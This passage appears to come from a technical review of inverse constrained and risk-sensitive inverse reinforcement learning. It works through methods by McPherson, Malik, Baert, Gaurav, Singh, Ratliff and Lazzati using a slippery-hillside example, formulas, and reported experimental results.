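Solving the whole task again for every candidate would be slow. McPherson and colleagues show that the learner can get F by working backwards from the end of the run, where F is 1:

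F(x) = Σ P_old(a | x) × exp(E[log F(x′)]), over the actions that the new constraint permits.

Here x′ is the next state, and P_old is the demonstrator's policy under the constraints adopted so far. The learner already needs that policy, so it can update the ratios for all the candidates in the same pass. The computation then grows no faster with task size than in the deterministic version.

### How strict a threshold?

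The learner must still choose a value of ψ(x) for each bad state. McPherson and colleagues prove that lowering a threshold never raises F. A lower threshold permits fewer actions, and having fewer alternatives makes the observed actions more probable. The strictest threshold consistent with the demonstrations therefore has the highest likelihood, or ties for it.

The learner sets ψ(x) to the largest chance of landing on x that the expert accepted at any step of any demonstration. If her riskiest step had a 3 percent chance of landing on x, then ψ(x) is 0.03.

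The threshold ψ(x) has a minimum, because in some states every available action carries some risk. In the slippery grid, a walker standing beside a bad cell has at least a one in seventy chance of slipping into it, whichever way she tries to move. A threshold below that would prohibit every action she could take. The learner therefore finds the lowest risk available in each state from which x is reachable, and never sets ψ(x) below the largest of these.

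The threshold is an estimate of how much risk the expert's instructions allow, but the learner calculates it from how much risk she took in her demonstrations. The two amounts are equal only if she reached the limit at least once.

### The grid test

McPherson and colleagues tested the search in their slippery grid, with a slip probability of 0.1 and every threshold set to 0.25. The 100 demonstrations came from a noisy simulated agent trying to reach a goal by a short route.

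The first five constraints the learner added were real. The first three raised the likelihood drastically, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. For the sixth, the learner wrongly picked a cell on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered. The real constraints still missing lay outside that area.

The ratio F suggests why, since a ban makes the demonstrations more probable only if an unconstrained demonstrator would sometimes have entered the forbidden cell. She would almost never enter a cell far from any sensible route, so F is close to 1 there whether or not the ban is real. She would occasionally enter a cell at the edge of the sensible routes, so if by chance none of the hundred runs does, a ban on that cell seems to explain the runs slightly better. Demonstrations therefore cannot reveal a prohibition on a cell that nobody wants to visit, however carefully the likelihood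 is computed.

The test is less informative about risk. The learner used a threshold of 0.25 for all its candidates, so the rule for setting thresholds from the data did not affect the choice. The simulated demonstrator was also risk-neutral, and noisy in exactly the way the learner assumed. The search's success in these conditions is encouraging, but the test does not show whether it would work with a cautious demonstrator.

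### How caution becomes a rule

The same cautious demonstrator was under no rule, but she went round the back on all ten trips at p = 0.1. The largest chance of a fall she accepted was 0, and the floor is also 0 because the detour is always available. The learner therefore sets ψ(fall) to 0 and records a hard ban on falling.

A limit of 0.05 would fit these ten trips equally well, since it also rules out the strip at p = 0.1. The rule breaks the tie in favour of 0, so it would also classify a demonstrator whose limit was actually 0.05 as someone forbidden to risk a fall.

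The bias is easier to see when there are several levels of risk. Suppose three strips run past the same ledge, with slip probabilities of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, and each riskier strip is a little quicker. The cautious walker uses the 0.02 strip, and the learner records 0.02 as a limit. But 0.02 is just the point at which, for these payoffs, the extra speed stopped being worth the extra danger to her. If the reward for speed went up, she might well move to the 0.06 strip, while a learner that treats 0.02 as a limit would stay on the 0.02 strip.

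The stopping rule rejects constraints that explain little, but it does not filter out such mistakes, because the gain in log-likelihood depends on how attractive the strip is to a risk-neutral walker, not on whether the ban exists. A ban on the strip raises the log-likelihood by 0.13 per detour at p = 0.2 and by 1.3 at p = 0.1. Any cut-off between these two figures would reject a genuine ban at p = 0.2 and accept an imaginary one at p = 0.1.

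The inferred threshold can also be too loose. It is the maximum over all recorded steps, so one careless step raises it permanently, and a single walk along the strip removes the strip ban from the list of candidates. The model allows for mistakes about which actions earn the most reward, but not about which actions are permitted. Thresholds will therefore tend to be too tight when there are few demonstrations from a careful person, and may be too loose when there are many from a careless one.

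### Networks in place of lists

A list of candidates is practical only when there are not too many states, and a robot arm whose joints can take any angle has infinitely many. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the running time of McPherson's method grows with the cube of the number of states.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood and replaces the list with a neural network. The network takes a state and an action and outputs a number φ between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the action is allowed in that state. The probability of a trajectory ζ is then proportional to exp(R(ζ)) multiplied by the φ of each of its steps.

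In each round, the learner first trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can within what φ currently allows. It then compares the policy's runs with the demonstrations, raising φ for the steps that the demonstrators took and lowering it for those that only the policy took. At the start φ allows everything, so on the hillside the policy uses the strip. The learner then lowers φ for the strip, the next policy goes round the back, and the learner no longer finds a difference between the policy's runs and the demonstrations.

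Multiplying the φ of every step makes the test of a whole trajectory very strict. A run of 100 steps, each with a φ of 0.99, scores only 0.37. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) objects that a single unfamiliar step can make an entire run fail the test, so the agent may become very conservative. The paper also warns of the opposite risk, that when φ is around 0.5 and the reward is large, the reward may outweigh φ and the agent may act unsafely.

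The likelihood is also the trajectory model's, which assumes certain outcomes. Baert and colleagues replaced it with causal entropy. Their learner matches the demonstrators' average feature counts, as in the causal model, but starts from the known reward. The multipliers λ that enforce the match therefore become a cost subtracted from that reward. Leaving out discounting,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ·f(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

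where f(s, a) gives the features of that step. After each round of policy training, λ rises for any feature that is more common in the policy's runs than in the demonstrations. It falls in the opposite case, but never below 0. The learned constraint is the cost λ·f. A second network can supply the features, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

To test the effect of chance, Baert and colleagues used a grid where the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell instead of taking its chosen action. As these random moves became more frequent, their method earned slightly less reward and broke the constraints slightly more often. Methods based on ordinary entropy, including that of Malik and colleagues, did well at low levels of randomness but failed as it rose. In a later version of the paper, Baert and colleagues added a method that searches for high-reward trajectories missing from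 the demonstrations. It recovered the constraints perfectly when outcomes were certain, but not consistently when they were random.

They also report a large advantage in a driving task built from recordings of German motorways, where other drivers make outcomes unpredictable. That result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's designers chose its constraints arbitrarily. Some runs also begin with a constraint already broken, so even an agent trained on the true constraints could not avoid violations.

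The results depend heavily on the temperature, the setting for how noisy the demonstrator is. In tests with a simulated swimming robot, violations occurred in 33 percent of time steps at a temperature of 0.00001, 0.2 percent at 0.0001, and 12 percent at 0.001. Baert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature for each task, but this is difficult when the true constraint is unknown, because there is nothing to tune against.

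Like the causal model it builds on, the method assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator. Baert and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem, warning that suboptimal demonstrations may lead the method to mistakenly assign high costs to regions. A cautious demonstrator is consistently suboptimal by a risk-neutral standard.

### Budgets on average cost

In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) argue that hard constraints make little sense in a stochastic environment, where no policy can reduce the chance of a violation to zero, so they learn a constraint on expected cost instead. The learner fixes the budget and fits a cost function, again by alternating between two steps. It finds the best policy within the budget, then raises the cost of all the policies found so far while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the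 budget. Policies that earn more reward than the demonstrators exceed the budget one after another, until only behaviour like theirs remains.

They tested different slip probabilities on a seven-by-seven grid to see how noise affects the result. The table gives the mean squared error of the learned constraint and the mismatch between the learned policy's states and actions and the demonstrators'. Lower is better for both.

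| Slip probability | Constraint error | Behaviour mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.29 |

A little slipping made the learned constraint more accurate, which Gaurav and colleagues attribute to the extra states that slips add to the data. At a slip probability of 0.5, the demonstrations were so noisy that this advantage disappeared. The match with the demonstrators' behaviour worsened as slipping increased. These are averages over five training runs in one small grid, so the exact turning point means little, but they show that some randomness can help.

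Gaurav and colleagues also ran the method of Malik and colleagues on four simple tasks without added slips. Its constraint errors were between 0.11 and 0.27, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 for Gaurav and colleagues' method. They suggest that the older method may need more careful tuning or may suit only simple constraints.

They write that it is hard to say whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both, and they assume a known reward "for simplicity". They expect that if the demonstrations are not optimal, their method will find some other constraint that makes them optimal.

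Their convergence proof shows how easily this can happen. It assumes that no other policy has the same average return as the demonstrator's, and at one point it uses a cost proportional to the reward. With a suitable budget, this cost gives the constraint "do not average more reward than the demonstrator did". That rules out every policy with a higher average return, whatever her reason for not choosing one. At p = 0.1 the cautious walker averages 6 when she could average 7, and a rule against averaging more than 6 fits her behavior perfectly. A sufficiently flexible cost function can always express an equivalent rule, even though nobody would propose one like this for a hillside.

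The ambiguity matters in a real case from the same paper, where the method learned from motorway recordings how much room drivers leave to the car in front. The required gap, measured between the centres of the cars, was roughly 60 to 80 metres at 20 metres per second and 125 to 150 metres at close to 40 metres per second. This is sensible driving, and all three methods compared found something similar. But nobody knows the true constraint, if there is one. We would also expect drivers who follow no rule but want to avoid crashing to leave a larger gap at higher speeds.

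### When a constraint is only a penalty

Baert's learned constraint enters the calculation as an amount subtracted from the reward, which raises the question of whether it differs from an ordinary reward penalty. In the environment where the learner found it, often it does not. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a standard result, strong duality, to show that one can fold an expected-cost constraint into the reward. The constrained demonstrator's behaviour is also optimal for an unconstrained one whose reward is

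r − ξ·c,

where c is the cost and ξ is a multiplier of the right size. The paper adds a warning that this modified reward may not carry over to other dynamics or other constraints.

For example, if a rule on the hillside allows an average of 0.05 falls per trip and p = 0.1, the best policy is to use the strip on half the trips. The penalty that matches this budget is 10 per fall, which lowers the strip's average value from 7 to 6 and leaves the walker indifferent between the routes. If the prize doubles to 20, the strip is worth 16 on average, but the budget still permits it on only half the trips. A walker who only subtracts 10 per fall values the strip at 15 and uses it every time, so she falls at twice the permitted rate. The penalty would have to rise to 100 to keep her within the budget.

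A learned constraint amounts to a learned penalty if the engineer transfers the cost with its multiplier already fixed. It still acts as a constraint if she transfers the cost and the budget, then recomputes the multiplier in the new setting. Baert and colleagues did this when they transferred a cost learned from a four-legged robot to one with two disabled legs.

Some methods learn a penalty on purpose. *Known Reward IRL*, one of the variants in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), models the demonstrator's reward as the known part plus a learned constraint term. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) subtract a learned penalty from the known reward. They prefer this to a ban because people break rules when enough is at stake, such as the speed limit in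 an emergency. In their grid, actions fail one time in ten, reaching the goal earns 10 points, and breaking a constraint loses 50, which someone with a big enough incentive would accept.

For a true prohibition this flexibility is a fault, since the effect of a penalty, as Liu and colleagues note, changes with the dynamics and the rewards. The effect also depends on what the learner attaches the penalty to. Suppose it has watched the cautious demonstrator take the detour every time at p = 0.1. A ban on the strip, a ban on any risk of falling, a penalty of 5.6 for using the strip and a penalty of 56 for each fall all fit almost equally well, since either penalty leaves only a 1 percent chance of taking the strip. They give different advice elsewhere:

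| What the learner inferred | p = 0.01 | p = 0 | p = 0.1, prize raised to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the strip | detour | detour | detour |
| Ban on any risk of falling | detour | strip | detour |
| Penalty of 5.6 for using the strip | detour | detour | strip |
| Penalty of 56 for each fall | strip | strip | strip |

A moderately risk-averse walker would behave as in the last row. If a learner misinterprets this caution, treating it as an extra penalty on the bad outcome is the least harmful mistake here, because the penalty's effect shrinks as the danger does. One penalty can stand in for risk aversion only because the hillside has a single bad outcome. With many possible returns, the learner would need a separate adjustment for each, and would effectively be fitting an attitude to risk.

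### Learning without unsafe data

The alternating methods can discover that the strip is forbidden only by training a policy that uses it. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot may fall off the ledge. An October 2026 method from Zhang and colleagues uses only safe demonstrations and avoids this danger by working with imagined violations.

The learner first fits a model of the dynamics to the demonstrated steps. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly at random, and predicts where the altered actions would lead. It scores each altered stretch by its reward plus an estimate of the reward the demonstrator could still get afterwards. If an altered stretch scores higher than the original, the learner treats it as breaking a constraint, since an optimal demonstrator would otherwise have chosen it. A neural network is trained to give such stretches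 a high constraint value. The training also uses the mathematical conditions that hold at a constrained optimum, where no small change in the actions can increase the reward without breaking the constraint.

In four simulated mazes, the method's inferred forbidden region overlapped the true one by 71 percent on average (shared area divided by combined area). ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs runs that may break the constraints, averaged 43 percent. On five simulated robots, the new method had 35 to 97 percent fewer violations than ICSDICE, but on some it also earned less reward.

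The accuracy of the inference depends on how close the demonstrator is to optimal. In a simpler version of the problem, the learner knew that the constraint was a wall and had to find its position from a single demonstration. The wall was at −3 for both of two robots. The learner placed it at −2.98 for one and at −2.05 for the other, which made the second robot's permitted area smaller than it really was. Zhang and colleagues link the larger error to demonstrations that met the optimality conditions less closely.

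This method does not account for attitude to risk, which is harmless when every action has one certain result but would cause trouble on slippery ground. A dynamics model fitted only to safe runs would have few or no falls in its training data, so it would probably predict a safe crossing and value the strip at close to 10. The learner would then mark the strip as forbidden, even at p = 0.2, where a risk-neutral walker would avoid it without any rule.

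SafeQIL (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) trains an agent without trying to recover the constraint. The agent learns the value of each action from the ordinary task reward in states that resemble the demonstrated ones, and from a safety penalty in unfamiliar states. Training also pushes the value of an action in an unfamiliar state down towards the value of the nearest demonstrated one, so that a large reward cannot draw the agent far from the demonstrations. Because the agent judges individual steps rather than whole runs, one doubtful step does not make every later step count as unsafe, and the agent can learn to return to familiar states.

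"Conservative" here describes how closely the agent keeps to the demonstrations, not whether it is averse to a spread of returns. The values are expected sums of reward, and the demonstrator is more likely to take actions with higher values, so she is again risk-neutral in the model. On the hillside, the agent would treat the strip as unfamiliar and hold its value down to about 6, the value of the detour. It would probably keep taking the detour after the ground had dried, without having inferred whether the strip was forbidden.

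## Inferring a demonstrator's attitude to risk

The methods in the last section inferred rules by assuming that the demonstrator was risk-neutral. Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that every route is allowed and infers how she weighs uncertain returns. If she goes round the back at p = 0.1, where the strip is worth 7 on average, the learner infers that she prefers a sure 6 and tries to estimate how risk-averse she is.

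To infer the demonstrator's attitude to risk, the learner needs a formula that turns the gamble on the strip into a single value and has a parameter for caution. Researchers use several such formulas, and the choice matters a good deal.

### Putting a value on a gamble

The simplest formula, mean-variance preference, subtracts a penalty for spread:

value = mean − k × variance,

where k says how much the demonstrator minds. The strip's two returns are 30 apart, so its variance is 30² × p × (1 − p). At p = 0.1 this is 81 and the strip is worth 7 − 81k. She takes the detour if k is above 1/81, or about 0.012.

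A penalty on variance counts against good surprises as well as bad ones, which leads to strange choices. A walker with k = 1/81 is indifferent between the routes when the prize on the strip is 10, and she takes the strip when the prize is 100. Above a prize of 760 she takes the detour again, because the variance grows with the square of the stakes while the mean grows only in proportion to them.

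A utility function, the curve that turns total return into value, avoids this as long as the curve always rises. A common choice is the exponential utility −exp(−a × return), where a larger a means more caution. A gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure return worth as much to her, is then:

certainty equivalent = −(1/a) × log E[exp(−a × return)].

With a = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the value of the strip is −10 × log(0.9 × e⁻¹ + 0.1 × e²), or about −0.7. This walker would accept a small certain loss rather than use the strip. A much smaller a would also explain the detour, because the strip's value is below 6 for any a above about 0.021.

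When a is −1, the formula becomes log E[exp(return)], which is the value the trajectory model assigned to the strip. That model therefore describes, in effect, a demonstrator who seeks risk.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, object to exponential utility because of the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that a little caution over moderate stakes implies absurd caution over large ones. For example, the walker with a = 0.1 would refuse a coin toss in which she would lose 7 on tails, however much she could win on heads.

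CVaR (conditional value at risk) ignores the better outcomes and averages the worst fraction α of cases. At p = 0.1 the worst 10 percent of trips along the strip are exactly the falls, so the CVaR at that level is −20. If α is larger than p, the worst cases include some safe crossings, and the average is

(−20 × p + 10 × (α − p)) / α = 10 − 30 × p/α.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean. At p = 0.1 it falls below 6 when α is below 0.75, so a walker who ignores slightly more than the luckiest quarter of cases already prefers the detour.

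CVaR belongs to a larger family, the coherent risk measures. These work on costs, which are returns with the sign reversed, and assign each uncertain cost Z a number ρ(Z). The family consists of every ρ that satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if one cost is no higher than another whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure cost raises the risk by exactly that amount.
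- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: two costs together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks, so spreading one's bets never hurts.

The walker who turns down a prize of 1,000 shows that mean-variance preference breaks monotonicity. Exponential utility breaks positive homogeneity, since doubling both payoffs on the strip changes the certainty equivalent from −0.7 to about −17 rather than doubling it.

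Positive homogeneity may not describe people well. It implies that someone who takes a gamble for pennies would also take it for thousands of pounds if all the payoffs grew in proportion.

| How the walker values the strip | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| Mean − 0.02 × variance | 5.4 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.1 | −0.7 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Mean of the worst 10% | −20 | 7 | 10 |

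At p = 0.1, the three cautious walkers value the strip very differently, but they all take the detour. At p = 0.01, they all take the strip. A learner that observes only their routes could not determine which formula is right.

### Caution that looks like a belief

At p = 0.01, a walker who judges the strip by the worst 10 percent of outcomes values it at 7. A risk-neutral walker who wrongly believes that p is 0.1 gives it the same value.

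The reason is that CVaR reweights outcomes. It averages over the worst fraction α of cases, and an outcome with probability P(i) can make up at most P(i)/α of them. CVaR is therefore the lowest average that weights q(i) within those limits can give. A fall is the worst outcome, so its weight rises to the limit, which is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 when p = 0.01 and α = 0.1. The walker's caution has the same effect as multiplying the slip probability by ten.

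Every coherent risk measure works this way. The representation theorem, which Singh and colleagues take from a 1999 paper by Artzner and others, is

ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], over the distributions q in some set B.

The demonstrator computes an ordinary expected cost, but under the worst distribution in the set, which Singh and colleagues call the risk envelope. The demonstrator is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and considers only the worst possible outcome if it contains every distribution.

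Such a rule satisfies the axioms. Expectations satisfy the first three, and taking a maximum preserves them. Subadditivity holds because the sum of two costs is evaluated under a single distribution, whereas each cost on its own is evaluated under the distribution that is worst for it.

The other direction, from the axioms to the envelope, uses a standard fact about convex functions. Because ρ is positively homogeneous and subadditive, it is the maximum of all the linear functions that never exceed it. With finitely many outcomes, a linear function is a weighted sum of the costs, Σ q(i) × Z(i). Monotonicity makes the weights nonnegative, and translation invariance makes them sum to 1. Each q is therefore a probability distribution, and ρ is the largest of the resulting expectations.

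The strip has only two outcomes, so its envelope is a range of slip probabilities, and only the highest probability in that range affects the strip's value. For any coherent attitude to risk the demonstrator might have, some risk-neutral walker who thinks a slip is more likely than the demonstrator does would value the strip identically.

The match holds only for one gamble at one slip probability. Under CVaR the effective slip probability is p/α, which falls to zero as the ground dries, whereas a walker with a fixed false belief keeps expecting to slip. The walker with the false belief also likes a bet that pays out if she slips, but the cautious walker is pessimistic about that bet too, because the worst distribution for it is the one with the fewest slips.

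Singh and colleagues describe a famous case of the same kind, the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the known urn whether they are offered $10 for drawing red or for drawing black. No single belief about the unknown urn explains both choices, but an envelope of beliefs does. Economists call this dislike of not knowing the odds ambiguity aversion, and a coherent risk measure does not separate it from a dislike of risk.

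### Recovering the risk envelope

Singh and colleagues infer the envelope without first choosing CVaR or any other member of the family. In the basic version, the learner knows the cost of every outcome and observes single decisions. It starts with the largest possible envelope and uses each decision to rule out part of it.

Suppose our walker chooses how many metres u to keep from the ledge. In calm air her loss is u², since distance wastes time. In a gust it is (u − 4)², since she would want to be four metres away. If she expects a gust with probability q, her expected loss is lowest at u = 4q. The true probability is 0.1, so a risk-neutral walker would keep 0.4 metres away, but our walker keeps one metre away.

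1. The learner looks for distributions under which one metre is optimal, meaning that no small change in u would lower the expected cost. Here the only one is q = 0.25.
2. It computes the expected cost of her choice under that distribution, which is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. If several distributions qualify, it takes the one with the highest cost.
3. It removes from the envelope every distribution under which her choice would cost more than 3. This leaves gust probabilities of 0.25 or less.

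The true envelope always lies inside the estimated one, so any error makes the demonstrator seem more cautious than she is. If costs are strictly convex in the action, the learner predicts her actions exactly after enough demonstrations. In a simulated system with three chance outcomes, about twenty demonstrations gave a close fit to the true envelope.

The learner can also handle an unknown cost if the cost is a weighted sum of known features. The calculation then involves products of two unknowns, a feature weight and an outcome probability. Singh and colleagues treat each product as a single unknown, which keeps the problem easy to solve. They then separate the weights from the probabilities by summing over one or the other. The separation is exact only if the estimated products factor into weights and probabilities, which the method does not enforce.

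For decisions in sequence they combine the envelope with noisy choice. In terms of reward, this changes one term in the soft Bellman equations of the causal model:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + min E_q[V(s′)], over the distributions q in the envelope.

The learner adjusts the sides of the envelope and the feature weights together to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, but the true envelope is no longer guaranteed to lie inside the estimated one.

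### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested this on ten people in a driving simulator. Each was told to follow a leading car as closely as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car carried on, sped up or slowed down with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The learner trained on a minute of a person's driving and then predicted that person's actions in a further run. A standard risk-neutral model did the same for comparison.

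The ten participants drove very differently. One stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. The model inferred that this driver put the probability of the leader braking between 0.5 and 0.85, when it was actually 0.3. It predicted the driver's following distance 22 percent more accurately than the risk-neutral model did. For another driver, who stayed about three lengths behind, the improvement was only 2.6 percent. The average improvement across all participants was about 11 percent.

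The risk-sensitive model's advantage was clearest when the cars were close. At one point, with less than four car lengths between them, it gave braking a probability of 0.89, and the cautious driver did brake, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the gap would shrink. The risk-sensitive model did worse in a few stretches where the cars were far apart and it predicted too much caution.

Singh and colleagues argue that adjusting the costs alone could not have achieved this, because both models gave the cautious driver "extremely similar" cost weights. Most of the weights are similar, but the weight on staying behind the leader, the one most closely tied to collisions, roughly doubled from 0.047 to 0.092. The costs may therefore reflect some of the driver's caution.

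The other difficulty is that the participants may have misjudged the probabilities, since nobody told them what these were and they had only a minute or so to learn them. A driver who thought that the leader braked half the time would have produced the same envelope. A driver who had learned to keep six car lengths as a rule probably would have too, because the model has no rules and can account for distance only through costs and probabilities.

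If the strip on the hillside were banned, the estimated slip probability would drift towards 1. Each detour is slightly more probable if the top of the envelope is higher, and there would be no trips along the strip to lower the estimate. The learner would conclude that the demonstrator considers only the worst case.

### Weighing losses against gains

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, take their model of caution from psychology. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and losses count for more. Taking the reference point as zero, the value of an outcome y is

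v(y) = k_gain × y^c_gain for gains, and −k_loss × |y|^c_loss for losses.

The ratio of k_loss to k_gain sets how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. Exponents below 1 describe a person who is risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, the usual pattern in experiments on one-off choices.

In a task with many steps it is not obvious what counts as a loss. Ratliff and Mazumdar use the temporal difference, which is the gap between what an action turned out to be worth and what the agent expected:

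y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where γ is the discount factor. For a risk-neutral agent the correct Q makes the average of y zero. For a risk-sensitive one, they require the average of v(y) to be zero. A loss is then any outcome that is worse than expected.

We can solve this for the strip with both exponents and k_gain set to 1. At p = 0.1, Q has to satisfy

0.9 × (10 − Q) = 0.1 × k_loss × (20 + Q).

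If k_loss is 1, Q is 7, the ordinary average. If losses count double, Q is about 4.5, the same value a risk-neutral walker would calculate if she believed p was 0.18. The detour becomes better once losses count about 1.4 times as much as gains.

The learner assumes that it knows the rewards, the transition probabilities and the general shape of v. It also assumes the same kind of noisy choice as the causal model, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × Q), where β is 1 divided by the temperature. It then improves its guess at the parameters by gradient descent:

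1. Compute Q for the current parameters by repeated updating.
2. Compute how Q would change if each parameter changed slightly. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that these derivatives satisfy an equation much like the one for Q, so the same kind of repeated updating finds them.
3. Move the parameters in the direction that makes the demonstrated actions more probable, and start again.

The search can get stuck at a poor solution, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. They also smoothed the prospect curve slightly, because its slope is infinite at the reference point when the exponents are below 1.

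In a grid world where moves went astray 7 percent of the time, they simulated agents ranging from risk-seeking to strongly averse to losses. The policies learned from 1,000 runs of each agent differed from the true ones by 0.05 or less on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and the most likely path was always the same. The choice of formula mattered more. When the agent had a prospect value function, the error was 0.054 if the learner fitted an exponential function and 0.015 if it fitted the correct form. An exponential curve bends the same way everywhere, so it cannot represent someone who avoids risk over gains but seeks it over losses.

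A further test used Uber's prices and travel times in Washington, D.C., to model a passenger who decides whether to take a ride now or wait for a lower fare. The passengers were simulated too, so these results show that the method recovers an attitude to risk when it is of the kind the method assumes, but they do not show that the method describes real people.

At p = 0.1, this learner would hardly detect a prohibition on the strip. With β = 4, the value Ratliff and Mazumdar used in their tests, a walker who counts losses double takes the detour 99.7 percent of the time, so a fairly ordinary dislike of losses would explain the whole record.

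### Why past earnings matter

In both approaches so far, adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the value of every option equally, so the demonstrator's choice cannot depend on what she has already earned. Exponential utility also has this property.

Lazzati and Metelli think a person's attitude to risk can depend on how much money they already have. They give the example of a choice between a safe €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. Someone with no money may well prefer the €50, while someone who has just earned €1,000 can afford to try for the €150.

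They therefore model a demonstrator who maximises the average of U(total return), where U is an increasing function applied once, to everything earned from start to finish. For example, a walker might have the utility √(20 + total). If she reaches the fork at p = 0.1 with nothing earned, the detour gives her a utility of 5.10 and the strip 4.93 on average, so she takes the detour. If she has already earned 20 that day, the strip gives 6.81 on average and the detour 6.78, so she takes the strip.

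An observer who recorded only positions would see the same walker make opposite choices at the same place. Ordinary IRL would treat this as noise. The constraint search of McPherson and colleagues would remove the ban on the strip from its list after one trip. That happens to be correct here, but the search would also infer a tolerance for falling that she does not have when her pockets are empty.

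To plan for such a demonstrator, one adds the running total to the state. The walker's state then becomes "at the fork with 20", and ordinary planning methods work again, with a single reward of U(total) at the end. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the task, so Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a grid of fixed steps to keep the number manageable.

Their learner knows the reward exactly, can draw samples of what any action would lead to, and assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Only U is unknown. It scores a candidate U by the shortfall

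(best average utility anyone could achieve) − (the demonstrator's average utility),

with both terms computed under that U. A shortfall of zero means that U explains the behaviour perfectly.

Suppose that, for the strip, a fall has a utility of 0 and the prize of 10 has a utility of 1, so only the utility of 6 is unknown. At p = 0.1 the strip has an average utility of 0.9, so the detour is optimal if the utility of 6 is at least 0.9. For a risk-neutral demonstrator, utility is a straight line and the utility of 6 is 26/30, or about 0.87, which is about 0.03 too low. Any value from 0.9 up to 1 fits the choice of the detour perfectly. Lazzati and Metelli show that demonstrations from several environments can narrow such a range.

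They offer two algorithms. CATY-UL takes a candidate utility, estimates the shortfall from the data and accepts the candidate if the shortfall is small enough. TRACTOR-UL searches for a good utility. It finds the best policy under its current guess and compares that policy's distribution of returns with the demonstrator's. It then lowers the utility of returns that the policy gets more often than the demonstrator does, and raises the utility of those the demonstrator gets more often. After each step it adjusts the utility so that it never decreases as the return grows. This resembles feature matching in maximum entropy IRL, except that TRACTOR-UL matches how often each total return occurs.

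### Fifteen people and a money game

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step game for imaginary money. The game has four levels, and higher levels pay more. At each step a player can take the standard payment and stay at the same level, take double the payment with a one in five chance of dropping a level, or take nothing for a one in three chance of moving up. The participants knew all the rules and probabilities. They gave their choices for various combinations of level, step and money already earned.

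Ten of the 15 researchers changed their choice depending on how much they had earned. Translation-invariant models can produce that only as noise, so this is fairly direct evidence against coherent risk measures and exponential utility as complete accounts of human caution. However, the group was small and the questions were hypothetical.

Lazzati and Metelli then asked how well some simple utilities explain the answers. The table gives the shortfall as a percentage of the best achievable utility, averaged over the participants.

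| Utility | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Straight line (risk-neutral) | 28% |
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |
| Each participant's own, from a questionnaire | 22% |

The questionnaire used the standard gamble, in which a person states what chance of €5,000 would be as good as a given sum for certain. The curve built from a person's answers did worse than a square root that is the same for everybody, even though the curve was fitted to that person. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot apply their attitude to single gambles consistently over five steps, and that the square root may happen to suit this game and do less well in others. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that someone's caution in one kind of task holds in another.

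For two of the participants, the shortfall was 1 percent or less under all four utilities. Their choices were sensible under almost any attitude to risk, so they revealed almost nothing about the participants' own.

If the strip is forbidden, the learner would infer a higher utility for 6. If the demonstrator takes the detour at p = 0.01, that utility must be at least 0.99. If the demonstrator still takes it at p = 0, 6 would need the same utility as 10, which the original model rules out because it requires a utility curve that always rises. In principle, the learner would then find that no utility curve fits, which is a useful sign that something other than caution explains the detour.

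In practice, however, a learner could mistake a ban for indifference to money. For technical reasons, TRACTOR-UL searches a slightly larger set of curves, including some with flat stretches. A curve that is flat between 6 and 10 means that the demonstrator places no value on the extra 4, which makes the detour optimal even on dry ground. One run on a participant's answers produced a utility curve that was flat from €1,000 to €3,000.

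### Fixing the attitude and inferring the rewards

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) choose the attitude to risk in advance rather than inferring it, usually CVaR over the worst 5 percent, and infer the rewards. They infer a distribution of possible rewards for each action in each state, whereas ordinary IRL assigns a single number. Their learner needs only a fixed set of recorded states and actions, plus a prior assumption about what the distributions look like.

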